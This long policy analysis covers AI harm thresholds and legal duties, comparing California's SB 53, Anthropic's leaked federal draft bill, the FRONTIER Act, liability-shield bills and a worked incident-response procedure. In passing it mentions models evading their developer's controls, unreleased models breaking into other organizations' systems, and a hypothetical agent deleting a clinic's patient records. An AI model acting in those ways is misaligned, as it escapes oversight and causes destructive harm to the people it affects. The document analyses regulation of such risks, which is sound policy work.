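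False alarms are the most serious practical objection. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detection system that finds 90 of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 110 for every attacker it found. Human review would remove many of them, but fear of liability would push a company to report the doubtful cases, and a police visit can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis.

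Users would also lose privacy. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists if they expected to be reported, and that fewer would then get treatment. The same could happen with people who tell ChatGPT about violent thoughts they do not intend to act on. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the case as a test of how developers should weigh threats of violence against confidentiality.

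A duty limited to conversations that staff have already reviewed would require no new surveillance, and it would have covered this case. But it would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations.

The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, lets providers give the contents of messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Whether the act covers ChatGPT is not settled. If it does, it would allow a report about an attack planned for tomorrow. It is less clear whether the act would have allowed OpenAI to hand over conversations in June 2025 that contained no definite plan. A court that imposed a broad duty to warn would have to resolve the conflict between that duty and the act.

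OpenAI's current rule goes further than the duty California places on therapists, because it can lead to a referral even when the user has named no target. A court that held OpenAI only to a therapist's duty would require less than the company has promised since February.

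## Anthropic's draft bill and the threshold for blocking a model

The lawsuits over ChatGPT began after people had died. A government that could block a dangerous model might act before anyone died, but SB 53 does not give California that power.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the federal government ask a court to stop the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress, and within days Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft.

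### The test for blocking a model

Both figures come from California law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the company copied the threshold from the state's existing standards. SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks that a developer's framework must cover. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government can take a product off the market, which is a much bigger step than requiring a document.

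The risk must also be foreseeable and imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, so imminence is an extra condition and may be the hardest to meet. If a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Commerce Department could argue that the danger is imminent as soon as the model is on sale, because anyone could start using it that day. The developer could reply that an attack would take months of laboratory work and that nobody is known to be planning one. OpenAI's old rule for calling the police also required an imminent threat and had a similar weakness in the Tumbler Ridge case.

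The harm must also have one of three causes. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) lists them as the creation or release of a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, and a cyberattack. California's list is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. On TechSpot's description, the draft's test would not cover a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent, however many people were at risk. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June policy proposal had a fourth category, AI that speeds up AI development. The draft deals with that danger elsewhere but does not make it a ground for blocking a model.

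The Commerce Department would have to prove its case before a federal judge in Washington, D.C. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would need to make a detailed argument separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

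Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That omission may matter less than he suggests, because American judges normally weigh the public interest on both sides before issuing an injunction. But the developer's lawyers could cite a statute that mentions only the harm of blocking the model.

Only Commerce could bring the case. The draft bars every other federal department, agency or office from suspending a model, and Hashim writes that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said that the new power would not replace the government's other national security authorities or its export controls. If he is right, the bar on other agencies would have large exceptions.

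Commerce would depend heavily on outside evaluators for its evidence. They would register with the department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that this period starts when the evaluator finishes its assessment, which could be well after it first notices the risk.

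### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, without first getting a judge's permission.

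The bill's threshold is almost the same as Anthropic's. PolicyRisk, another tracker, summarizes catastrophic risk under the bill as a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. The summary omits serious injuries. If it is complete, a risk of 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet Anthropic's threshold but not the FRONTIER Act's.

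The two bills differ far more in who has to go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until Commerce persuades a judge, whereas the FRONTIER Act removes it when the secretary issues the order. A developer that disagreed would presumably have to challenge the order afterward. It would also face a harder argument, because judges usually give agencies some latitude on technical findings. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison.

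Evaluators would also need a license under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They too would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. Licensing would not remove the conflict of interest, because developers would still choose and hire their own evaluators, but it would let the government set standards for who may do the work. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

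| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The secretary of commerce | Nobody, under this law |
| Harm that must be at risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in property damage | Not applicable |
| Must the risk be imminent? | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
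| Outside evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a federal license | Not required |
| Source | Stanciuc; Hashim | BillTrack50; PolicyRisk | AGORA |

A House bill prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion would also authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

### A model expected to cause 30 deaths

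If a model were almost certain to cause a cyberattack that killed 30 people and did little other damage, Commerce could not block it under Anthropic's draft, and the secretary could not issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 would not even require the developer's framework to address the risk.

The answer changes if "expected" means an average. A model with a one in ten chance of causing an attack that kills 300 people would also cause 30 deaths on average, but the possible attack is six times the threshold of 50. Both federal bills could cover that model if the risk were imminent. The threshold only sets how severe the possible event must be, so a judge or official would still have to decide how likely it must be. A one in ten chance would probably be enough, but a one in a million chance probably would not.

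State law might still apply to the model that is certain to kill 30 people. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI under older state laws, and a similar suit could seek to restrict a dangerous model. But Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. As a result, a state judge might be able to act against a model that threatened 30 people but not one that threatened 3,000.

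Many small harms would be even harder to fit into either bill. If criminals used a model to trick a million people out of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, twice the financial threshold. But ordinary fraud is not one of the three causes in Anthropic's draft, and each theft would look like a separate incident under the FRONTIER Act. The sexual images that Grok produced and the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI would fall outside both bills for similar reasons.

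Blocking the whole model would often be the wrong remedy for harms like these. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 30 deaths a year and prevent more than that by prompting people to see a doctor in time. A better filter, an age check or a warning could reduce the deaths without taking the service away from everyone else. A high threshold for blocking is therefore defensible, provided other laws require those smaller measures.

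### Who drew the line

Much of the public criticism concerned the numerical threshold. TechSpot remarked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem under the draft, and Tech Times UK reported that critics complained technology companies would be setting an acceptable body count.

Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, replies that a threshold for blocking a release does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. Murder is still a crime when there is only one victim. Cimino likewise said that the threshold would not absolve companies of civil liability. Any numerical threshold will also exclude cases just below it.

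California's legislature had already put the number into law, so it is also a little unfair to accuse Anthropic of inventing it. But Anthropic had endorsed that law, so it supported the number both there and in its own draft bill.

Neely's more serious objection is that companies tend to set standards they can meet. He expects the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to matter more than the headline figure. Anthropic's influence on the draft is easiest to see in these details. The rule against deference, the instruction to consider harm to the developer and the limits on who may bring a case did not come from California's law, and all three make a model harder to block.

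### Acting too late or too freely

Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. His argument is strongest for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. A court order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so even a week's delay could make the order useless. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw, although an attacker may already have gotten what they needed from it.

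Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because, earlier in 2026, it withdrew two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all users after the Trump administration sent it an export control directive. Anthropic argued then that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise very critical of the draft, agrees that the episode was handled badly and says it damaged relations with allies. But if the draft leaves export controls in place, as Cimino said, it would not prevent the government from using them this way again.

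Cimino also compared the proposed court order to the urgent orders available against workplace and chemical dangers. The comparison supports using courts but not the threshold of 50, because under the federal workplace safety law the government can ask a judge to stop an imminent danger that could kill a single worker. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is more disruptive than closing one unsafe trench, so a higher threshold may be reasonable, but Anthropic would need to explain why it should be so much higher.

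A clear test is useful because developers can prepare for a rule they can read in advance, and Neely considers one that a court can enforce far more useful than voluntary principles. Congress could keep that advantage and still allow faster action, for example by letting the secretary suspend a model for ten days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. If the secretary was wrong, the developer would lose ten days of sales. That is a modest loss if the alternative is to leave the model in use during a 72-hour report, a detailed petition and a hearing.

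### Overriding state law

Congress can override state laws on a subject, even those stricter than its own, which is called preemption. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and Hashim writes that both federal bills would override all three.

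The draft would leave other state laws in place, including those on child safety and civil rights. Cimino said it would also preserve whistleblower laws and the states' common law on liability. The Raine family could therefore still sue OpenAI for negligence. The FRONTIER Act similarly leaves consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states.

Congress could remove duties for lesser harms without replacing them. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control that injures one person. If Congress overrode that rule and required reports only about imminent risks to more than 50 people, the developer would no longer have to tell any government about the injury, and California could not restore the duty. The injured person could sue only after finding out what had happened, which would be harder without a report. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem because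 the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, according to PolicyRisk, includes loss of control and stolen weights.

Preemption would also prevent states from closing gaps they discover later. In August, OpenAI asked California to require reports when unreleased models break into other organizations' systems. California might be unable to adopt that rule under either bill because it concerns incident reporting. Hashim adds that Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the states excluded as well, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

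Anthropic supports preemption because it says developers need common national standards for matters such as disclosure and incident reporting. Cimino also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation. National standards make sense for testing a model that the developer sells in every state. But Congress could set a minimum and let states add to it. This would protect injured people more, though developers would have less uniformity.

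Anthropic's own June proposal was more cautious than the draft. In it, Anthropic wrote that preemption should cover only the functions Congress expressly chose to regulate, and that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law.

### What Anthropic has done since

Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the new text would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Neither change would restore state requirements to report smaller incidents, and he still listed incident reporting among the areas that need a common federal standard. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but did not propose new figures.

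On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes legislation based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. On December 7, Amodei distanced himself from the October text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read it and said his team had gone beyond its intended task. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised version.

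Congress has not passed either approach. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on a separate bill, which sources described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Those talks had stalled earlier because Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek or impose injunctions, as Newsquawk reported in *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its status, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will then control both houses, and he describes the rules under discussion for 2027 as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". Such a floor would let California keep its duty to report a single injury.

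## Which duties should apply below a company's own threshold

Unless Congress overrides them, state laws still apply to a harm that stays below every threshold in a developer's framework. Section 5(c) of SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other law and relieves no one of those other duties.

### What a developer gains by following its framework

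Suppose a developer tests a model as its framework promises, finds it below every threshold and publishes the results. A month later, an agent running on the model deletes a dental clinic's patient records. California's attorney general could not accuse the developer of breaking its framework, but the clinic could still sue for negligence. The developer could use its test results as evidence that it had been careful, but they would not bar the claim.

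Section 5(c) does not give the clinic a new claim, so the clinic still has to find a law that covers its loss and prove everything that law requires. The clause limits only the effect of SB 53, so another statute could excuse a developer.

Other parts of section 5 treat large and small harms differently. Cities and counties may not adopt their own rules specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but this restriction does not cover lesser harms. SB 53 would therefore stop Los Angeles from requiring a frontier developer to prepare for biological attacks, but not from regulating apps that undress people in photographs.

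SB 53 defers to the company in a few places. Whether a developer has broken its framework depends on the thresholds and promises it wrote into it. The developer also decides how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report, and explains in the framework how it makes that decision.

The EU Code of Practice also lets signatories set their own risk tiers, although the Commission can still find that a company has failed to deal with a risk. A developer accused under one of these provisions can reasonably cite its threshold as a defense. But the threshold is no defense to a charge of failing to report a critical safety incident, and in a negligence case the company's own rules are only evidence of what due care required.

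Employees have less protection when they report smaller harms. SB 53 protects safety staff who disclose a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. An employee who warns that a chatbot is harming individual teenagers may be reporting neither. That employee would then have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of law. If no law clearly prohibits what the chatbot is doing, the employee may have little protection under either statute.

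### The cases compared

| Case | Why the threshold did not apply | Law that applied | What the law required | Before or after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company definitions: a hypothetical cyberattack that kills 60 people | Too few deaths for OpenAI's "severe harm"; no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy | SB 53 | A framework that addresses the risk, and an incident report | Both |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A risk assessment and measurable tiers | Before |
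| GPT-5.3-Codex | No known harm; OpenAI said its promise of safeguards did not cover the model | SB 53 | Compliance with the company's own framework | Before |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No injuries, and losses far below the thresholds | Probably the EU AI Act; California's older laws, if the state wins its case | A report to the AI Office; possibly penalties and changes in practice | After |
| Grok images | xAI did not track this kind of harm | Platform, deepfake and child abuse laws; the EU ban since December 2026 | Risk assessments and removal; under the ban, safeguards in the system | Both in law, but regulators acted after |
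| Deaths linked to ChatGPT | OpenAI did not track this kind of harm, and each case involved few deaths | Negligence, product liability and consumer protection law | Compensation, penalties or product changes, if the plaintiffs win | After |
| Anthropic's draft bill: a hypothetical model expected to cause 30 deaths | Below the threshold for blocking a model | Possibly older state laws | Possibly a court order | Before, if a court agreed |

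Most of the duties that applied before any harm occurred came from rules that named a specific danger, such as manipulation or sexual images. General law covered the widest range of harms, but mostly after someone had been harmed. The five positions below differ mainly on who should name dangers in advance and what should happen with dangers nobody has named.

### Keep frameworks narrow

Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve their voluntary frameworks for the gravest risks and handle other harms through usage policies, product rules and compliance documents. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a similar focus for legislation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), he wants qualified outsiders to test advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could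 accelerate the other three. Tests for these risks would reveal little about self-harm or sexual images.

The best argument for this position is that capability thresholds suit some dangers much better than others. A test can show that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. But a fairly weak model can produce a fake nude from someone's photograph or agree too readily with a distressed teenager, so a company that waited for a threshold would act too late. A framework that covered hundreds of harms might also draw evaluators away from the few risks their tests are most useful for.

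This position relies on general law for everything else. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the existing law "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave people without redress. People often do not know that AI has affected them. An applicant can hardly sue over a discriminatory hiring system if she thinks a human manager rejected her.

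The committee also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. For example, a letting agency with five employees might sign a contract that makes it liable for every mistake by its tenant-screening software, including errors that only the developer could correct. The committee wants those best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

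Narrow statutes can fill some of these gaps without changing a company's framework. According to the Assembly analysis, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. That duty applies before anyone is injured and does not depend on a number of deaths.

But legislatures do not always pass such laws. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular outside audits, but the final law does not. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. When legislators do act, they often respond to an injury that has already happened. The EU ban on nudification took effect eleven months after the surge of Grok images.

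Narrow frameworks are therefore reasonable for companies, but they leave a lot of work to legislators. A company that defends its narrow framework by pointing to other laws has a weaker argument if it lobbies against those laws.

### Cover or explain

A legislature could instead use legal definitions as a minimum. For each harm that an applicable law treats as serious, a company would have to describe its tests and safeguards in its framework or explain there why it left the harm out. Similarly, British listed companies must follow the national corporate governance code or explain why they have not.

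The EU Code already requires signatories to cover four named risks, and SB 53 does the same for catastrophic risk as California defines it, but neither extends this requirement to every serious harm.

The rule would make omissions visible. In August 2025, xAI would have had to state that its framework did not cover sexual images of real people, and either name another safeguard or admit that it had none. A regulator could then have asked about the problem four months before the photo feature appeared. OpenAI would have had to say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet when it stopped tracking it as a risk.

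The burden on a developer would depend on how many definitions of harm its framework had to list. If a developer sells a model in 40 countries and each has 25 relevant definitions of serious harm, the framework would need up to 1,000 entries. Lawyers would write most of them, and readers would struggle to find the important ones. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a short list of harms and letting the company refer to a separate document for each.

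Companies would also have a reason to explain rather than cover, because an explanation commits them to much less than a promise does. A company might satisfy the rule by writing "We address this through our usage policy," even if nobody enforces the policy.

This proposal is the least burdensome of the five and would do the least on its own. It would give journalists, regulators and plaintiffs better information, but even a well-written explanation would not have removed any images from X. The proposal would work best alongside a power to reject inadequate explanations.

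### Common thresholds for every company

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) objects that companies have set their thresholds with little justification and often measure them with private tests. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or compare companies. If one developer adopts a weaker threshold, its competitors come under pressure to do the same.

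They propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, which would leave companies free to be stricter. The minimum needs a shared measure because companies currently measure different things. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm is likely. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

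For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the proposed unit is expected harm. For each kind of attack, the calculation multiplies the number of attempts per year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h). The contribution of AI is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it:

additional expected harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

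Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the harm rises to $45 million, so AI adds $25 million. The method then adjusts this additional harm for how the company releases the model. If limiting access to vetted customers reduced the additional harm to a fifth, it would be $5 million. If publishing the weights doubled the additional harm, it would be $50 million.

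This method counts many small harms together, so it would capture a wave of small thefts that SB 53 might treat as separate incidents.

Reliable numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a regulator set its threshold at a 1 percent increase in that damage, the threshold would be $5 billion on the central estimate but could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion within the interval. A threshold based on reported losses would be much lower, because victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about 3 percent of the global estimate.

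The paper acknowledges this problem, describing its inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative and finding too little evidence to set any number for biological risk. For automated AI research, it replaces expected harm with a test of whether a model breaks the previous trend in AI progress.

Common thresholds would also do little about most of the harms in the table. The proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, which the main frameworks already mostly track. It would not cover the deaths linked to ChatGPT or the Grok images. A regulator could extend the calculation to some of these harms, but a breach of one person's rights is hard to convert into dollars and would add little to a global total.

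Common thresholds are most useful for disputes within the existing categories. A common cyber threshold might have required Anthropic to restore the category it dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy. To enforce one, however, a government would need a body with the power to audit and penalize companies.

### Let government decide how much risk is acceptable

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", which is accountable to Parliament. The committee also recommends a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

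The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but is not a regulator, and depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. In September, another Commons committee had already written to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements covered events like the Hugging Face intrusion and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

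The case for government control rests partly on legitimacy. A developer earns money from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the risk. Those people can vote for a government that sets the limit, but they have no vote on the developer's framework. This reasoning applies to small harms as well as large ones.

A duty to prevent harm would also apply to dangers that legislators had not foreseen. Once a developer could foresee humiliating or violent images that the EU's nudification ban does not cover, the duty could require it to guard against them. Legislators would not need to pass a new law for each kind of image.

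Such a duty cannot require developers to prevent every harm, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in some. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people only "so far as is reasonably practicable". A similar limit would let an AI developer weigh the seriousness of a risk against the difficulty of reducing it. But developers would not know exactly what the duty required until a regulator or court had decided some cases.

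Expertise is another problem. California considered creating a seven-member commission to set AI safety standards. According to the Assembly analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field in which people use AI. A government could consult specialists, but its decisions would then take longer. Even under an existing law, Ofcom's investigation of X had produced no provisional finding after nine months.

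The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also acknowledges that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament can regulate what those firms sell in Britain, but it would find it harder to control internal testing in California or copies of a model published online.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded to some of these concerns on November 30. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026), records four principles: human control of AI, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Burnham called them the start of a conversation before the UK's presidency of the G20. They do not include a level of acceptable risk or a legal duty to prevent harm.

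Of the five positions, this one would do the most to address a serious harm that nobody had named in advance. Its weakness is uncertainty, which the government could reduce by publishing examples and adding specific rules as it learns. The committee also recommends targeted laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and warns that each has limits if used alone.

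### Protect companies that comply

The fifth position is to protect developers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. Lawmakers in California and Illinois considered this approach, but neither state has adopted it.

In California, the original version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorize private organizations to certify AI models. *SB 813 (McNerney)*, an April 2025 analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee, explains that certification would have been an affirmative defense in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. A developer with a certified model could have won such a case even if the plaintiff proved that the developer had been careless.

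This protection would have applied to harms of any size. If such a law had covered ChatGPT before Adam Raine's death, and a private organization had certified the model, OpenAI might have defeated his parents' negligence claim without a trial about what it should have done differently.

Supporters thought the reward would encourage companies to accept outside scrutiny. Certification costs money, and a company that gained nothing from it might not take part. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the plan as a predictable framework that avoided heavy-handed regulation, but warned lawmakers not to decide too early which rules should exist and who should certify compliance.

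The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the risk of liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and that immunity removes that reason and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. The committee also found weaknesses in the certification system. The certifying organizations would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have modified their plans. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

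The legislature weakened the protection and then removed it. The bill's history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later version would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. A plaintiff could have overcome it with evidence. Since plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, the change would have restored much of what the original bill took from them.

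Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under one of the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. No developer has to commission an audit, and breaking a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. Auditors may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for recognizing expert auditors, so the law may have little effect in court before then.

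This is a sensible compromise. A careful audit should help a developer show that it took reasonable care, but a jury should still be able to find that the auditor tested for the wrong danger. For example, an excellent audit of biological risks would be weak evidence that a company had protected suicidal teenagers.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers only from liability for "critical harms", which the bill defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would have qualified for this protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency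 report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

Under the bill, families could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to an attack that killed 99 people, but if the attack had killed 100, the developer could have been immune from all the claims. The bill also did not require the 100 casualties to come from a single incident, so a developer might have argued that a later injury extended its immunity to earlier ones.

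SB 3444 gave companies more control over the legal standard than SB 53 does. It set no minimum for the thresholds in a protocol, so a company could write a lenient protocol, follow it until release and qualify for protection. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety and security requirements. Signing the EU Code might therefore have protected a developer from lawsuits in Illinois, although it is not conclusive proof of compliance in Europe.

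OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, according to an April report, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Some policy experts considered it more extreme than bills the company had backed before, according to *Wired*, as quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The bill made little progress, and the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is the Senate's return of the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

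A liability shield like the one in SB 3444 would not have changed the lawsuits over individual deaths, because those cases involve far fewer than 100 people. The original SB 813 would have affected them directly. If legislators want to reward companies for accepting outside scrutiny, they could reduce the penalties for late or incomplete paperwork without limiting injured people's claims.

### A procedure for a developer

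Developers cannot wait for legislators to choose among these positions. The following procedure combines elements of the laws and cases above, but no statute or company framework prescribes all of it.

1. Identify each law that applies by its own terms. The developer should establish what happened, where, to whom and through which system, then compare those facts with AI laws, platform law, general law and any code it has signed. It should leave its own thresholds out of this step. A first list within hours is more useful than a perfect one after a deadline has passed.
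2. Meet the urgent duties. The developer should record when it discovered the harm, because several deadlines start then. It should stop the harm if it can, report by the earliest applicable deadline, remove illegal material, and warn people who are still in danger. It should also preserve the evidence before changing the system.
3. Consult the company's threshold where a law refers to it. Under SB 53, this means checking whether the developer kept the promises in its framework and whether it should have published a new transparency report. The answer does not cancel any duty from the first two steps.
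4. Match the safeguards to the harm. Better protection for model weights would not have helped the people in the Grok images. The developer should find out what would have prevented this event, test it, and check that it works in normal use.
5. Review the threshold. The developer should decide whether to add the harm to its framework, lower an existing threshold, or handle the harm elsewhere, and write down its reasons. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publication applies to any material change.

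The order in which a company checks its legal duties and its own framework matters most when a model is below every threshold in the framework. If staff start with the framework, they may conclude that nothing important has happened and miss a legal deadline.

### Testing the procedure on a faulty update

Suppose a large developer updates its chatbot on March 1, 2027. The update causes the chatbot to confuse two units of measurement when people ask about a heart medicine. A man in Lyon dies after taking the dose the chatbot recommended, and three people in Sacramento go to the hospital. On March 5, a doctor sends the developer the man's conversation with the chatbot. The developer has signed the EU Code, and its own safety framework does not mention medical advice.

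The developer first checks the laws. In the EU, a death that an AI system causes directly or indirectly is a serious incident. In California, the event probably isn't a critical safety incident. An attorney general could argue that the developer had lost control of the model, but under that reading, almost every malfunction that injures someone would count as a loss of control. The injured people and the dead man's family may also have claims under general law.

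On Friday, the developer withdraws the update, saves a copy for investigators and searches its records, where it finds 4,200 conversations with the wrong dose. It warns those users the same day, since some may be about to take the medicine. Under the Code, it has ten days to report the death to the AI Office, so its first report is due by March 15. It can send a short report before it has proved exactly why the model made the mistake.

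SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers would probably not apply, even though thousands of people might be at risk. The rule covers only critical safety incidents. Negligence law gives the developer a strong reason to warn users quickly, but sets no fixed deadline.

The biology tests in the developer's framework are irrelevant to the report in Europe and do not excuse the faulty advice. Under SB 53, the framework matters only for deciding whether the March 1 update substantially changed the model. If it did under the company's own criteria, the developer should have published a transparency report by the day of the update. If the criteria do not cover such an update, the developer may have had no duty to publish anything.

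The developer could check every recommended dose against a reliable medical database and test the model on a fixed set of medical questions before each update. A capability threshold would add little, because a less capable model could make the same mistake. When the developer reviews its framework, it could therefore leave the thresholds unchanged, put the new tests in its product safety rules and publish its reasons.

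Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, so the injured people in Sacramento could not be sure product liability law would help them. If all the victims had been in California, it would also be unclear whether the developer had to report to the AI Office, because the EU definition of a serious incident does not specify where the victim must be.

The law helps least if pharmacists notice the error before anyone takes the medicine. The faulty update and the 4,200 wrong answers would be the same, but without a death or an injury, the developer would probably have no duty to report them to the AI Office or to any of the three states.
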